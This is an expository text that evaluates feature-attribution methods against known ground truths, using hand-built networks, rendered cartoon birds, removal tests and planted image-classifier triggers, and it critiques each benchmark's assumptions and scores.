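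A picture with both boxes and a B has the label 1, and its known region is the two boxes. Removing the small box changes the label, but removing the large one doesn't, because the label then depends on the B, which also gives 1. Occlusion could therefore measure the effect of removing each object exactly and still disagree with the known region. In the group where the gradient-based methods did worst, with a large box and a B, the effects of removal match the known region, since removing the box changes the label and removing the letter doesn't. Highlighting the letter more than the box is therefore a real failure of those methods.

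Checking accuracy in every group can't resolve the ambiguous cases, because a network could reach the same labels by a different route. It could look at the letter first:

- If the letter is A, answer 1 only if both boxes are present.
- If the letter is B, answer 0 only if the large box is present without the small one.
- If there is no letter, answer 1 only if the small box is present.

This procedure gives the right label in all ten groups used for the rule. It uses the letter in every picture, while Kim and colleagues' version ignores the letter whenever the large box is present. Under these conditional rules, the known region therefore depends partly on how the experimenter wrote the rule, which the group check can't verify.

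## What does a model built by hand reveal about attribution methods?

Kim and colleagues could check which label their networks gave to each group of pictures, but not how the networks arrived at it. In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every weight themselves instead of training the network, so they know what it computes from every pixel.

The main network identifies the most common colour in a picture. Each picture has a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20) and four shapes at random positions. Each shape is a triangle, square or circle with its own colour, but about half of its pixels, scattered at random, have the background colour. The network checks each pixel for a few chosen colours, counts the pixels of each colour, and turns the counts into probabilities.

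### Detecting a number, then a colour

The detector relies on ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. It first checks whether an integer $x$ is greater than some number $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

If $x$ is at most $i$, both inner terms are 0, and so is the result. If $x$ is greater than $i$, the inner terms are $x-i$ and $x-i-1$, which differ by 1.

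An integer equals $N$ if it is greater than $N-1$ but not greater than $N$. The detector for $N$ is therefore

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For $N = 127$ this gives:

| $x$ | Greater than 126? | Greater than 127? | $I_{127}(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 127 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A colour is three integers, so the colour detector adds up three number detectors and subtracts 2:

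$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

In the detector for the orange (255, 127, 0), an orange pixel matches all three numbers, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. A pixel with the values (255, 127, 1) matches only two, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0. The background matches none, which gives −2, and ReLU turns this into 0.

Convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, then add up the detections. In the simplest version, every weight is 1. Training would rarely produce such even weights, so Zhang and colleagues also use a version with several grids of irregular weights that sum to 1 at each position, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last layers just pass the counts on, and are included because image classifiers usually end with such layers.

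### Why every coloured pixel matters

Let $n_k$ be the number of pixels of colour $k$. Changing one of them to the background colour lowers $n_k$ by 1, wherever the pixel is. Every pixel of a given colour is therefore equally relevant to that colour's count, so we know that this network uses the whole square, not only its corners.

The network converts the counts to probabilities with the softmax function:

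$$p_k = \frac{e^{n_k}}{\sum_j e^{n_j}}.$$

Orange pixels raise the probability of "orange", and pixels of the three competing colours lower it. For a mostly orange picture, the known answer is therefore 1 for orange pixels, −1 for pixels of the competing colours and 0 for the background.

The known answer's score of −1 for every pixel of a competing colour is partly a convention. Suppose the counts are 300 for orange and 280, 200 and 100 for the others. Removing any one pixel of the runner-up raises the probability of orange by about one billionth, while removing any one pixel of the rarest colour raises it by about 78 orders of magnitude less. Before the softmax, removing either pixel has no effect on the orange count. The known answer correctly shows which pixels matter and in which direction, but a method that gave the competing colours unequal scores would not necessarily be wrong.

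### A built-in reaction to strange colours

So far the network simply ignores any colour that it doesn't count. To imitate the erratic responses that trained networks can give to out-of-distribution inputs, Zhang and colleagues added extra channels that compute

$$R(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Big),$$

where the sum includes the four chosen colours and the background. $R$ is 0 for all of these and 1 for anything else. The extra channels feed into the counting layers through random connections, so an unfamiliar colour disturbs the counts unpredictably.

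Black, (0, 0, 0), is an unfamiliar colour. It looks almost the same as the background and is a common default replacement value.

### Which methods pass

The tests score each map by soft F1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Some methods pass or fail depending on a single setting.

| Method | Type | Setting or scoring | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | perturbation-based | black replacement | no |
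| Occlusion | perturbation-based | true background as replacement | yes |
| LIME | perturbation-based | Felzenszwalb segmentation | no |
| LIME | perturbation-based | Quickshift segmentation | yes |
| LIME | perturbation-based | SAM segmentation | yes |
| Mask optimisation | perturbation-based | positive pixels only | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | black reference image | no |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | true background as reference | yes |
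| DeepSHAP | gradient-based | signs ignored | yes |
| DeepSHAP | gradient-based | signs scored separately | no |

A black occlusion patch that covers only background hides nothing the network counts, but it introduces up to 25 pixels (5 × 5) of an unfamiliar colour, which change the output. Occlusion then assigns importance to empty background. If the patch is filled with the true background instead, the output doesn't change and the patch gets exactly zero. Integrated Gradients also improves with the true background as its reference image, because every background pixel then matches the reference and gets zero.

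This is unusually clear evidence that the replacement value alone can determine whether a map is faithful, because the network, the pictures and the patches stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that different replacement values made both methods highlight different objects in ordinary photographs. But nobody knows which value, if any, the network treats as background in a photograph.

**LIME.** Felzenszwalb and Quickshift are older algorithms that group neighbouring pixels by colour. SAM (Segment Anything Model) is a large neural network trained to outline objects. Raising the pass mark to 0.6 makes Quickshift fail too, so only SAM passes.

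LIME with SAM could hardly have done much better than that. A map that marks whole shapes evenly has a recall of 1, but half of the pixels inside each shape are background, so its precision is about 0.5. Its F1 is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

To score higher, LIME would need superpixels small enough to separate the coloured specks from the background between them.

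Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME with SAM on two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and reported cleaner maps that fit human perception better. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because SAM draws neat outlines around objects whether or not the network uses those objects.

Mask optimisation, which searches for the best mask, found most of the pixels of the winning colour, so its recall was high, but its mask also included many other pixels. Zhang and colleagues smoothed the known region as well, because the method produces smooth masks, and counted only positive pixels, because it can't return negative scores. With these adjustments it passed, as did the gradient-based method Grad-CAM.

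At least part of the low precision comes from the settings. The mask had to cover 10 percent of the picture, or about 5,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. If the winning colour has fewer pixels than that, even a perfect search has to include irrelevant ones. The method also hid pixels by blurring them, which produces unfamiliar colours by mixing a shape's colours with the background.

DeepSHAP's confusion of signs also appeared on a photograph, where it gave positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use DeepSHAP to find relevant features but not to tell whether those features raise or lower the output. The evidence for this is a little weaker than it seems, because they used a black reference image, which this network treats as unfamiliar.

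The rankings of the methods also depend on how the network reacts to unfamiliar colours. Among eight methods scored on positive pixels, LIME ranked first and occlusion sixth. In a version of the network described as free of the unfamiliar-colour effect, LIME again ranked first and occlusion rose to second. But the second ranking counted positive and negative pixels together, so occlusion's improvement may have more than one cause.

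### When patches fail without strange colours

A related network from the same paper has 17 layers, ten convolutional and seven linear, and about 675,000 weights. It counts the white pixels on a black background, divides the count by 30 and outputs the remainder, so an image with 100 white pixels gives 10.

The last layers compute the remainder by repeated subtraction. To find the remainder of 8 divided by 5, for example, they compute 8, 8 − 5 = 3 and 8 − 10 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The differences between successive results (8, 3 and 0) are 5 and 3. A detector for the number 5 removes the 5, which leaves the remainder, 3.

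The true background here is black, so a black occlusion patch introduces nothing unfamiliar. LRP, DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients had almost perfect precision and recall. Occlusion ranked below these three gradient-based methods and guided backpropagation.

One reason is that occlusion measures the effect of whole patches. Hiding any single white pixel lowers the output from 10 to 9. A patch that hides 10 white pixels lowers it to 0, a drop of 10. A patch that hides 12 leaves 88, whose remainder is 28, so the output rises by 18. Two nearly identical patches therefore get scores of opposite sign, although every white pixel plays the same role. Taking absolute values removes the signs but not the difference in size. The patches also cover black pixels, so those pixels get some of the credit too.

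Although no one would expect an image classifier to compute remainders, the example shows that occlusion can correctly measure the effect of removing a patch and still mislead someone who wants to know about the pixels in it.

### Small tests for single behaviours

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to tables of numbers. It is named after unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Each hand-built network has one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another, and comes with a program that generates suitable data. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same data, so the results show what difference the hand-set weights make.

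In the cancellation test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that usually predicts a lower risk when a patient's temperature is normal, but in which temperature has no effect on the prediction if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the interaction test, a categorical feature determines how much another feature counts, as when a client's age group determines the weight of their salary in a credit score.

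The table gives each method's mean squared error against the known answer, averaged over five runs. "Shapley sampling" estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

| Method | Type | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
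| DeepLIFT | gradient-based | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley sampling | perturbation-based | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | perturbation-based | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME | perturbation-based | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

On the simplest network, a weighted sum, all of these methods had an error of zero. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and KernelSHAP on the other networks to the linear models that both methods fit, which can't represent cancellation or interaction. That can't be the whole explanation for KernelSHAP, because it estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling. The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 must come from the estimation, most likely from using too few samples.

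Lee and colleagues define the known answer by setting features to zero in a fixed order. In the cancellation test, they start with the cancelling feature and then move to the feature it cancels. For example, if the temperature would add 3 to the output but the drug cancels this effect, they set the drug to zero first and then the temperature.

| Way of giving credit | Temperature | Drug |
|---|---|---|
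| known answer | 3 | −3 |
| exact Shapley values | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| hiding one feature at a time | 0 | −3 |
| gradient-based methods on the hand-built network | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values differ from the known answer because they average over both orders of adding the features, and neither feature changes the output when the drug comes first. The squared errors total 4.5 for exact Shapley values and 18 for the gradient-based methods, a ratio of four to one. The measured errors, 0.055 and 0.175, have a ratio of about three to one. Most of Shapley sampling's error therefore probably comes from a different definition of attribution rather than a mistake about the network.

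The interaction test favours the gradient-based methods in the same way. Suppose a client's salary is 2, and its weight is 3 in the client's category and 1 in the other. The output is then 6, and the known answer assigns 6 to the salary and 0 to the category. But switching the category lowers the output from 6 to 2, so the network uses it. Exact Shapley values would be 4 for the salary and 2 for the category, which the test counts as an error. The perfect scores of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT show that these methods agree with the chosen order of removal, not that they are better at finding what the network uses.

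Someone who knows every weight in a network can work out what it computes, but still has to decide how to divide credit among features that work together. AttributionLab mostly avoids this problem because its network counts pixels one by one.

### Doing without a network

The table also shows that, in the interaction test, replacing a hand-built network with a trained one changed the errors of perturbation-based methods much less than those of gradient-based methods. Perturbation-based methods such as LIME and occlusion use only the model's inputs and outputs. If two models give the same output for every input, these methods produce the same map for both, apart from sampling noise. Gradient-based methods can produce different maps because the score they pass backwards depends on the layers between the output and the input.

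A test of LIME or occlusion doesn't need a neural network. Riccardo Guidotti proposed generating classifiers that follow explicit rules and taking the correct explanation directly from the rules. In the version for images, described by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, a program divides each black image into a grid of cells and fills some of them. It inserts a particular pattern into half of the images. The classifier detects only that pattern, so the pattern is the region a correct explanation should highlight.

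A rule gives a definite, predictable answer for every input, even a picture with half of its cells blacked out, so any error must come from the attribution method itself, for example from large patches or too few masks. Rule-based classifiers are therefore a useful complement to AttributionLab's main network, where errors can also come from unfamiliar colours. But images without the pattern are awkward, as are Tjoa and Guan's pictures without a cell.

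Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that rule-based classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. The plain gradient, LRP and Grad-CAM need a network with layers, so a benchmark that compares both types of method has to use a network.

Even with an explicit formula, the known answer can be derived incorrectly. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a guide to the teex software library, describes a variant of Guidotti's approach for tables of numbers. The program generates a random formula as the classifier and uses the formula's derivative as the correct importance of each feature. It then rescales each feature's importance across all the observations it is explaining.

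The guide's output shows a problem with this last step. The known answer for the first observation, which has four features, is (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) in the full dataset of 100 observations, (1, 1, 1, −1) in a group of ten and (1, 1, 1, 1) on its own. The fourth feature's value changes from negative to positive even though the classifier and the observation stay the same. No attribution method that explains one observation at a time could match all three answers. The derivative also differs from what perturbation-based methods measure, because their results depend on the replacement value too.

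### Cutting the connections in a trained network

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele keep a trained network's weights and change only how its parts are connected. Their test, DiFull, uses ImageNet photographs and two standard networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. It arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and passes each through the network separately. Each photograph also has its own final classifier, so the other three cannot affect its class score. Any importance that a map of that score assigns to the other three is certainly wrong.

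With the same grid in an ordinary network, it can be unclear whether an attribution is wrong. In one example, the grid contains two dogs of different breeds, and occlusion marks both when used to explain the network's output for the first breed. The breeds share many features, so the network may have used the second dog as evidence for the first breed, which is impossible in DiFull.

Rao and colleagues put two images of the same class, such as two photographs of one breed, in opposite corners to detect methods that mark everything typical of the class. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls inside the correct cell. A map with evenly spread values scores 0.25. They computed 2,000 maps with each method.

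The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect, because the derivative of the score with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM often marked both copies of the repeated class. It averages gradients over the whole grid before building its map, which removes the information about which copy affected the score.

Occlusion also did well, since hiding a disconnected photograph can't change the output. Importance leaks only through patches that straddle a border. Rao and colleagues moved 16-pixel patches 8 pixels at a time over a 448 by 448 pixel grid, so importance can spread at most 8 pixels past the border. For a corner cell, this strip has an area only about 7 percent of the cell's.

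RISE did poorly. It marked the right cell in around half of the cases, and its other maps were noisy. Rao and colleagues explain that a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it happens to be visible together with pixels that matter. On average, though, this only produces RISE's usual constant background. If that constant is 0.5 and the pixels in the correct cell get 0.6, the raw map's score is

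$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29,$$

which is hardly better than an even map, no matter how many masks RISE uses. Subtracting the constant would fix this part of the problem. The rest is probably noise, because they used only 1,000 masks, compared with at least 4,000 in the original RISE experiments.

DiFull's advantage over AttributionLab is that its networks have learned their features from real photographs, but its known answer is much less precise. The test establishes which three quarters of the grid can't matter, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't evaluate a map inside the correct cell. A method that highlighted the grass instead of the dog would get a perfect score as long as it stayed within the right photograph. Occlusion and the gradient-based methods could hardly fail this test, so their high scores are weak evidence that they are faithful in general.

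### Does it matter that nobody trained the network?

Zhang and colleagues concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and that they didn't test transformers, the design behind many recent image models. They argue that a single failure is enough to refute a claim that a method works on every model of a given type.

This is valid, but each failure refutes only a narrow claim. The occlusion result refutes the claim that occlusion with black patches is faithful on every convolutional network. It doesn't refute occlusion in general, since the method passed with another replacement value. I doubt many users would explicitly defend the narrow claim, but anyone who leaves the replacement value at its default relies on something like it.

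Zhang and colleagues put in the model's reaction to strange colours by hand, and whether the failure tells us anything about trained networks depends mainly on that reaction. Their detectors are so narrow that a pixel one level out of 255 away from orange is as unfamiliar as a bright purple one. Trained networks usually tolerate such small differences, and many would probably treat black and very dark grey almost alike. The experiment shows what happens to occlusion if a network reacts erratically to the replacement value, but not how often trained networks react that way.

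Irregular weights and a realistic number of layers matter for gradient-based methods, which work through the layers, but not for occlusion maps, which depend only on the model's outputs. For perturbation-based methods, a hand-built model is realistic enough if it responds to partly hidden pictures roughly as a trained network would.

Lee and colleagues also accept that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real use. They argue, however, that only a hand-built model is guaranteed to behave as intended, that behaviours such as interaction and cancellation occur in real applications, and that their trained networks provide a comparison. That comparison partly supports the concern. In the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but only 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation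 over many neurons, so fewer of the gradients vanish. If so, the hand-set weights exaggerated how badly Integrated Gradients handles cancellation.

But an unnatural network can also expose a fault that is easy to miss in a trained one. In another test by Lee and colleagues, some features add the same amount to every class's score. The softmax cancels this out, so these features have no effect on the probabilities and should get zero attribution. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the library Captum, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built network and 0.002 on the trained one. The researchers traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong output. When they explained the scores before the softmax and normalised them as DeepLIFT's designers recommend, the error fell to zero.

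## Can the known region be found by removing parts or planting a trigger?

A hand-built network has known weights but may not behave like a trained one. To learn what a trained network uses, experimenters can remove part of a picture and measure how the output changes. They can also train the network on data with a planted feature that it needs to get the labels right.

### Birds with removable parts

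In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered cartoon birds from 3D models. Each bird has a body and five removable parts, chosen from 4 types of beak, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tail, which gives 2,592 possible birds. They picked 50 of these at random as the species that a network has to learn. They rendered 50,000 pictures for training and 500 for testing, varying the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background.

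Because the scene is a 3D model, the program can render the same picture without the beak and show whatever was behind it. A network trained only on complete birds might still react erratically to one without a beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from half of the training pictures. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learned to give them equal probability.

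The importance of part $S_j$ is then the change in the network's score for the species when that part disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

To test a saliency map, Hesse and colleagues add up its scores over the pixels of each of the five parts, rank the parts by these totals, and compare that ranking with the ranking by $g_j$. The test score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation and runs from −1 to 1, so a random ranking gets about 0.5 rather than 0.

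The known answer here comes from the network's own responses, not from the labelling rule, so two networks that use different parts get different known answers. The price is a simplification that Hesse and colleagues acknowledge: they treat each part as if it acted alone, though a real network may combine parts. (Four parts are usually enough to identify a species, so removing one may lower the score without changing the answer.)

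### What the birds revealed

The table shows part-ranking scores for four methods that Hesse and colleagues ran on all three of their standard networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional. Input × gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value.

| Method | Type | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | perturbation-based | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
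| Grad-CAM | gradient-based | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | gradient-based | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

RISE's 0.79 is the best result of the study's 24 combinations of network and method, but it corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. On ResNet-50, RISE's correlation was 0.12, hardly better than a random order. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either existing methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably rank them by importance, or a saliency map is too simple a description of the network.

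Hesse and colleagues also checked whether the parts a map marks are sufficient and necessary for the network's answer. LIME did well on this measure of completeness, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 depending on the network. Integrated Gradients scored 0.86 to 0.95 and RISE only 0.70 to 0.79. They suggest that RISE's coarse maps don't locate small parts well.

LIME's overall score was nevertheless about 0.3, compared with more than 0.8 for Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues treated LIME's output as a yes-or-no map, which can't rank the parts, and entered zeros for the two measures that need a ranking. But LIME computes a coefficient for every superpixel, so the overall score mostly reflects this choice and doesn't measure how well LIME would have ranked the parts.

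RISE may have a similar problem because its maps have a constant background. If that background is 0.5, the scores in a wing of 1,000 pixels add up to at least 500, while those in an eye of 50 pixels at 0.6 per pixel add up to 30. Unless someone subtracts the background first, RISE's ranking will largely follow the size of the parts.

Researchers disagree about which conversion to use for networks that explain their predictions by comparing patches of a picture with learned prototypes. When Hesse and colleagues drew boxes around the matching patches, one such network, ProtoPNet, ranked the parts worse than chance (0.24). Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, argue that similarity maps suit these networks better. They found that using these maps changes the scores enough to call the original conclusions into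 question.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

The 2026 benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extends the removal test to binary images, time series and tables. The binary images show the birds as white silhouettes on black. This left 47 of the 50 species, because some differed only in colour. Each time series records the distance from the centre of a silhouette to points along its outline, in up to 1,251 steps. The tables have three numerical features.

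The table gives average scores, where higher is better for both SIM and AUC. A dash means that the benchmark doesn't include that combination.

| Method | Type | Silhouettes, SIM | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, SIM | Time series, AUC | Tables, SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | perturbation-based | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | perturbation-based | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
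| RISE | perturbation-based | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.71 | – |
| Plain gradient | gradient-based | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient-based | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | gradient-based | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.64 |

On the silhouettes, LIME has the best AUC and the worst SIM. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that its superpixels separate the bird from the background, so background pixels get little or no importance, but that LIME doesn't divide the importance correctly among the parts. The replacement value also helps, because LIME hides superpixels by painting them black, which changes nothing where the picture is already black. A white silhouette has no colour boundary between wing and body, so nothing makes the superpixels follow the parts.

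The small lead of the gradient-based methods on SIM is weak evidence. The plain gradient's SIM has a standard deviation of 0.43 around its average of 0.38. For a score between 0 and 1, this is possible only if more than a quarter of the pictures scored above 0.5. Yet the same maps had an AUC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of just 0.03, so they ranked the pixels no better than chance on nearly every picture. Maps like that should not overlap closely with small body parts. Some of the high values may therefore come from blank maps or from the way the benchmark rescales them. (KernelSHAP's stated standard deviation for SIM, 1.21, is impossible for such a score. It matches the figure for its KL divergence, so it is probably a copying error.)

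The removal is also less clean than in the original birds. As the paper describes it, the program removes a part by painting its pixels black. An eye lies inside the outline, so painting it black leaves a hole in the silhouette that a bird without that eye would not have. If the training pictures have no such holes, the known answer depends on out-of-distribution inputs after all.

RISE did best on the time series, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take as a sign that perturbation-based methods suit sequential data. But they compared only methods that don't need gradients, so the result can't show an advantage over gradient-based ones. KernelSHAP failed almost completely. It treated every time step as a separate feature, and one step out of a thousand rarely matters. The classifier was also fairly poor, with an F1 of 0.63. This matters less than it would in a test based on labels, because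 the removals measure what the classifier does even when it is wrong.

But removing a tail also shortens the outline. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed so that each time step refers to the same place on the bird before and after the removal. This preserves the distances, but unless the program resamples the outline, every point after the missing tail moves to an earlier step. The measured effect may then include the effect of this shift.

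### Is the removal test circular?

The plain gradient's near-perfect score on the tables looks like the clearest result in the benchmark, but it follows almost directly from how the benchmark defines importance. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/100. The importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when that feature goes down by one step:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - h\,u_j) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}, \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{100},$$

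where $u_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. This is the standard way to approximate a derivative. SIM's rescaling removes the factor $h$, so the test compares the derivative with an approximation of itself.

The other methods measure something else. The benchmark's settings for LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all use zero as the replacement or reference value, so these methods ask what happens between the actual value and zero. The rule behind the labels shows how much this matters. The label is 1 if

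$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6.$$

For simplicity, suppose the model outputs the sum on the left, and take the row (0.9, 0.3, 0.5). The three features then have the following importances, rescaled to add up to 1.

| How importance is measured | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | SIM with the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one step down (the known answer) | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
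| derivative | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| setting the feature to zero | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The first feature is near the top of its range, where the sine curve is almost flat, so a small step hardly changes the output. Setting the feature to zero, however, removes most of the output. The last two rows are both accurate about the model, but one scores 0.99 and the other 0.50. The benchmark therefore shows that the gradient captures the effect of small steps, not that it is more faithful on tables.

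Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defend the small step because it needs no replacement value and always produces a valid row. These are real advantages, and the test suits a user who wants to know the effect of small changes. It is poorly suited to explaining why a loan applicant's income mattered at all.

Removing whole parts favours perturbation-based methods in the same way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same formula to describe the way many attribution methods estimate importance and to define the known answer. Occlusion, which isn't among the nine methods they tested, would get a perfect score if it could remove exactly the right parts and fill in the true background, because it would be computing the known answer.

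This circularity is milder than the deletion test's, where a method and a test can share the errors that grey holes cause. When the removals produce familiar pictures, as in FunnyBirds, the method and the test share only the definition of importance. The test can still measure how much occlusion loses by using square patches instead of real parts. It can't show that the effect of removing one part is a better definition of importance than, for example, a Shapley value.

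The shared definition has helped perturbation-based methods only a little. Averaged over the three networks in the FunnyBirds table, RISE ranks the parts best, scoring 0.69 against 0.67 for Grad-CAM and 0.64 for Integrated Gradients. On the silhouettes, perturbation-based methods had no advantage on SIM. Ordinary masks and superpixels evidently differ enough from real parts to cancel most of the benefit.

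An evaluator could reduce the bias without making new pictures. The FunnyBirds networks were trained on birds with any number of parts missing, so all $2^5 = 32$ versions of a test bird resemble their training data. The outputs for those 32 versions are enough to compute both the effect of removing each part alone and the exact Shapley values. Each attribution method could then be tested against the definition of importance it is meant to follow.

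The same circularity appears when the test uses real photographs. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each ImageNet picture into patches, usually 16, and delete one at a time. The known answer is again a set of occlusion scores, so occlusion with the same patches and replacement value would score perfectly by definition. Hesse and colleagues leave it out, and RISE is the only perturbation-based method they include. Before the test, they fine-tune the network on pictures, half of which lack one random patch, to make the holes familiar. For ResNet-50, this left accuracy on intact pictures almost unchanged, at about 77 percent, but raised accuracy from 42 to 54 percent on pictures missing their most damaging patch. Much of the original damage may therefore have come from the unfamiliar hole, though the network may also have learned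 to rely on other parts of the picture.

### Planting a trigger

A planted feature gives a known region that doesn't depend on any attribution method's formula. The usual example, from computer security, is a trojan, or backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a network so that a particular feature, the trigger, causes an unexpected output.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a network trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers are 64-by-64-pixel pictures pasted into 224-by-224-pixel photographs. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network classify a photograph as a bullfrog. They pasted each trigger into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. They also varied its colours and position and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't rely on a sharp border alone. When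 pasted into new photographs, the smiley worked 95.8 percent of the time.

They then ran 16 attribution methods, ten gradient-based and six perturbation-based, on 100 photographs with pasted triggers. The known region is the area of the trigger. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask of that area. A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated map scores about 0. They also compared each map with an edge detector, which does not use the network.

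Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, Shapley sampling, the plain gradient and two other perturbation-based methods did somewhat better than it on average, while KernelSHAP did not. In an earlier version of the analysis, Casper and colleagues instead measured the average absolute distance from the mask, and every method except occlusion nearly always did worse than a blank map. That measure favors blank maps when the region is small, so the comparison with the edge detector is more informative.

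The result is encouraging for occlusion but narrow. The trigger is a single square that fills 8 percent of the picture, which suits a method that slides a square patch across it. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features. They also used the methods as supplied by a software library, so better settings might have helped some of the other methods.

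### Is the trigger all the network uses?

For two of the four pasted triggers, the network clearly uses more than the trigger. A green star makes it output "orangutan" only if the photograph shows a wallet, and a strawberry makes it output "goose" only if the photograph shows a red wolf. Casper and colleagues enforced this by also pasting the star into pictures of other things without changing their labels. The network therefore has to use both the star and the wallet, and a faithful map would mark both. But the mask covers only the star, so a map loses points for correctly marking the wallet.

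The smiley works on almost any photograph, and its success rate is good evidence that the network needs little else, but the network may not need the whole smiley. If it reacts to only one half, a map that evenly marks exactly that half is faithful, but its correlation with the full mask is only 0.69.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object to an earlier trojan test because it doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. Their benchmark keeps a clean copy of each picture and replaces the pixels that a map marks in the triggered picture with the same pixels from the clean copy, which show the true background. If the marked pixels are the ones that matter, the network should return to its original prediction, even if the map marks only half of the trigger. However, this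 is still a removal test, and a picture with only part of its trigger replaced may be an unfamiliar input.

It is less certain that a network uses a planted feature when the label stays correct, because the network can use the original content instead. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-rays from a cancer centre that stamps the time on its images. A network may learn to predict cancer from the stamp, but it may also use the tumour. The paper found this problem in an earlier test that assumed a network would use only the background to tell dogs from birds. A network trained on that dataset could reach high accuracy from either the background or the animal alone.

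Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the original content useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each a new label by tossing a coin. They then altered only the pictures with the positive label, in one of five ways:

- blurring the edges of the picture;
- darkening the centre;
- shifting the colours in a stripe;
- adding noise to a stripe;
- adding a watermark.

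A network that does not use the alteration would be right half of the time on average. Its chance of getting 95 percent of 200 test pictures right by luck is about 1 in $10^{44}$, so high accuracy shows that the network uses the alteration.

The known region also has to include places where something is missing. If only positive pictures have a watermark, a network can recognise a negative picture by the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the known region in both kinds of picture as the area where the watermark could appear.

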